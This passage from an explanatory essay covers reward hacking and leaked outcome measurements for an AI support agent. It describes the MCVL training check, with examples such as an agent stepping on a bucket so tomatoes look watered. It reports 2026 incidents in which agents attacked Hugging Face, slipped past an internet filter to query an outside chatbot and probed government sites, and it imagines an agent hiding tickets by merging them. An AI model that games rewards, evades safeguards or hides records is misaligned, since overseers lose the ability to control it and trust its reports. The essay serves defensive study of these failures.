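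The rule of acting on the lowest estimate also rejects good updates. An update whose true benefit equals the standard deviation of the errors would pass a single measurement 84% of the time, but three independent ones only 60% of the time. The rule assumes that at least one measurement doesn't share the others' upward bias. It also uses up some of the company's limited chances to consult held-out results, because the company selects updates using all of them.

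Removing permissions can limit harm without relying on any measurement. If the agent can issue at most 40 refunds a day of at most $50 each, it cannot give away more than $2,000 a day, even if every judge, search and log is wrong. Without permission to merge tickets, it cannot hide a second ticket by merging it. The company still has to know which permissions are dangerous and enforce the limits outside the agent. These limits do not stop the agent from telling a customer that her router will settle down in a few weeks.

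### Testing an experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues' alternative, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), lets training continue but checks suspicious experiences first. It works with agents that learn from stored records of single steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Besides a critic, the agent has a reward model, which here predicts the reward for a single step. When a new record arrives, MCVL does the following:

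1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction, and accepts the record if the two are close.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new record and one without it, for the same number of updates.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting points and scores them with the current reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It accepts the record if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

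In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but one cell gives a spurious reward of 5 points, which leads the agent to push the box down. On the first visit to that cell, the reward differs from the reward model's prediction. The copy trained on that visit starts to head for the cell and moves the box up less often. The frozen reward model has not been trained on the 5 points, so it scores this copy lower and MCVL discards the record of the visit.

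Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each copy's score is within ε of its true value, MCVL rejects any record that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. If ε is 3, a policy worth 50 might score 47 and one worth 44.5 might score 47.5, so MCVL could accept a loss of 5.5 but never one above 6. The guarantee covers a single decision, so losses below 2ε could add up over many accepted records.

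With an exact simulator and enough test runs of n steps, the error satisfies

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R is the reward model's largest error per step and ε_Q is the critic's largest error. For a γ of 0.99, an ε_R of 0.01 and an ε_Q of 5, the bound falls from 4.6 with ten steps to 2.5 with a hundred, because longer runs rely less on the critic. Both errors are differences from the true reward, so a company cannot calculate them without some independent measurement of outcomes.

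The experiments covered the four grid games and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Ordinary training led to reward hacking, while MCVL ended with about the same true performance as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Comparing the agent before and after only one update did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update hardly changes behaviour. Replacing the reward in rejected records with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the records. The penalty discouraged the copies from trying the hack, so later checks had less to detect.

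Further tests show that MCVL depends on a clean start. In Box Moving, every run avoided hacking after 300 steps of practice in a version without the spurious cell, but with no practice MCVL did no better than ordinary training. A frozen reward model without the checks matched the best results in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit came from having clean early data. The checks helped in the other two. Without them, the agent in Absent Supervisor began to hack the reward, and in one run with a simulated robot the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

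Tomato Watering is the task that comes closest to losing its measurement of outcomes, because the agent can step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented this only when its simulator tracked the real tomatoes, so it needed information the bucket could not affect. In most of the other tasks, the researchers also scored the copies in the true environment rather than in a learned model of it.

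Another weakness of MCVL after a leak is that its reward model keeps learning from accepted records, so it is not a held-out measurement. If the reward model's early data already reward a bad habit, MCVL will preserve that habit. The support desk would need to start from conversations whose outcomes technicians had confirmed. It would probably also have to test conversations in batches instead of one at a time, since each check involves training two copies of the agent. These experiments do not show that the method works for a language model.

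### The training pauses of 2026

Several training pauses in 2026 show how companies use stopping rules in practice, though the companies paused because agents had acted dangerously, not because they had discovered that an outcome measurement had leaked. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

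OpenAI stopped again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. As of 7 October 2026, there seems to be no public report that it has resumed.

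OpenAI restarted after the August pause, and another incident followed about three weeks later. Its safeguards at the time did not block the route the agent used, though this doesn't prove that the restart was too early. The September condition is better than a fixed number of weeks, since waiting alone doesn't fix anything, but it depends on the company's confidence, which outsiders cannot check. A stronger rule would specify in advance which test must be passed and who will judge it. The NRC guidance has a similar principle for protection systems that lose power. A restart should not automatically take equipment out of its safe state, and the operator decides on any later changes under set procedures.

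### Choices for the support desk

The company should write its own rules for responding to a leak before one happens, while nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. The right response depends mainly on whether the company still has a measurement that the leak did not affect and whether it can determine when the leak happened.

| What the company finds | What it does first | What this still assumes | What it needs before training resumes |
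|---|---|---|---|
| The judge could read later tickets from a known date | Restores the agent and judge from before that date | The old versions and their data are clean | A sample of the judge's inputs without later tickets, and technicians' visits that confirm the telephone answers |
| The same leak, but nobody can date it | Freezes the agent, lets only staff close tickets, and sends technicians to a random sample of homes | The agent does no serious harm before the visits are finished | A starting version whose training data the company can trace |
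| Recurrence falls, but the telephone answers do not improve | Freezes updates and investigates | The present agent is good enough to keep working | An explanation that technicians' visits support |
| The agent has hidden second tickets by merging them | Removes its write access and gives the affected tickets to staff | The company has found every route to the records | A log that the agent cannot change, and a successful test of its isolation |
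| The telephone survey breaks down, but the search and router logs still work | Counts the survey as one vote to stop | The search and the logs do not share a fault | A working survey, or another measurement in its place |
| All three measurements use the same faulty customer list | Sends urgent tickets to staff and has them approve the agent's other replies | Staff have time to read the replies and can recognise bad ones | At least two measurements with separately checked lists |

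If a finding fits two rows, the company should take the more restrictive of the two first steps, because it can restore a permission within minutes but may need months to find out which customers went without a working router.
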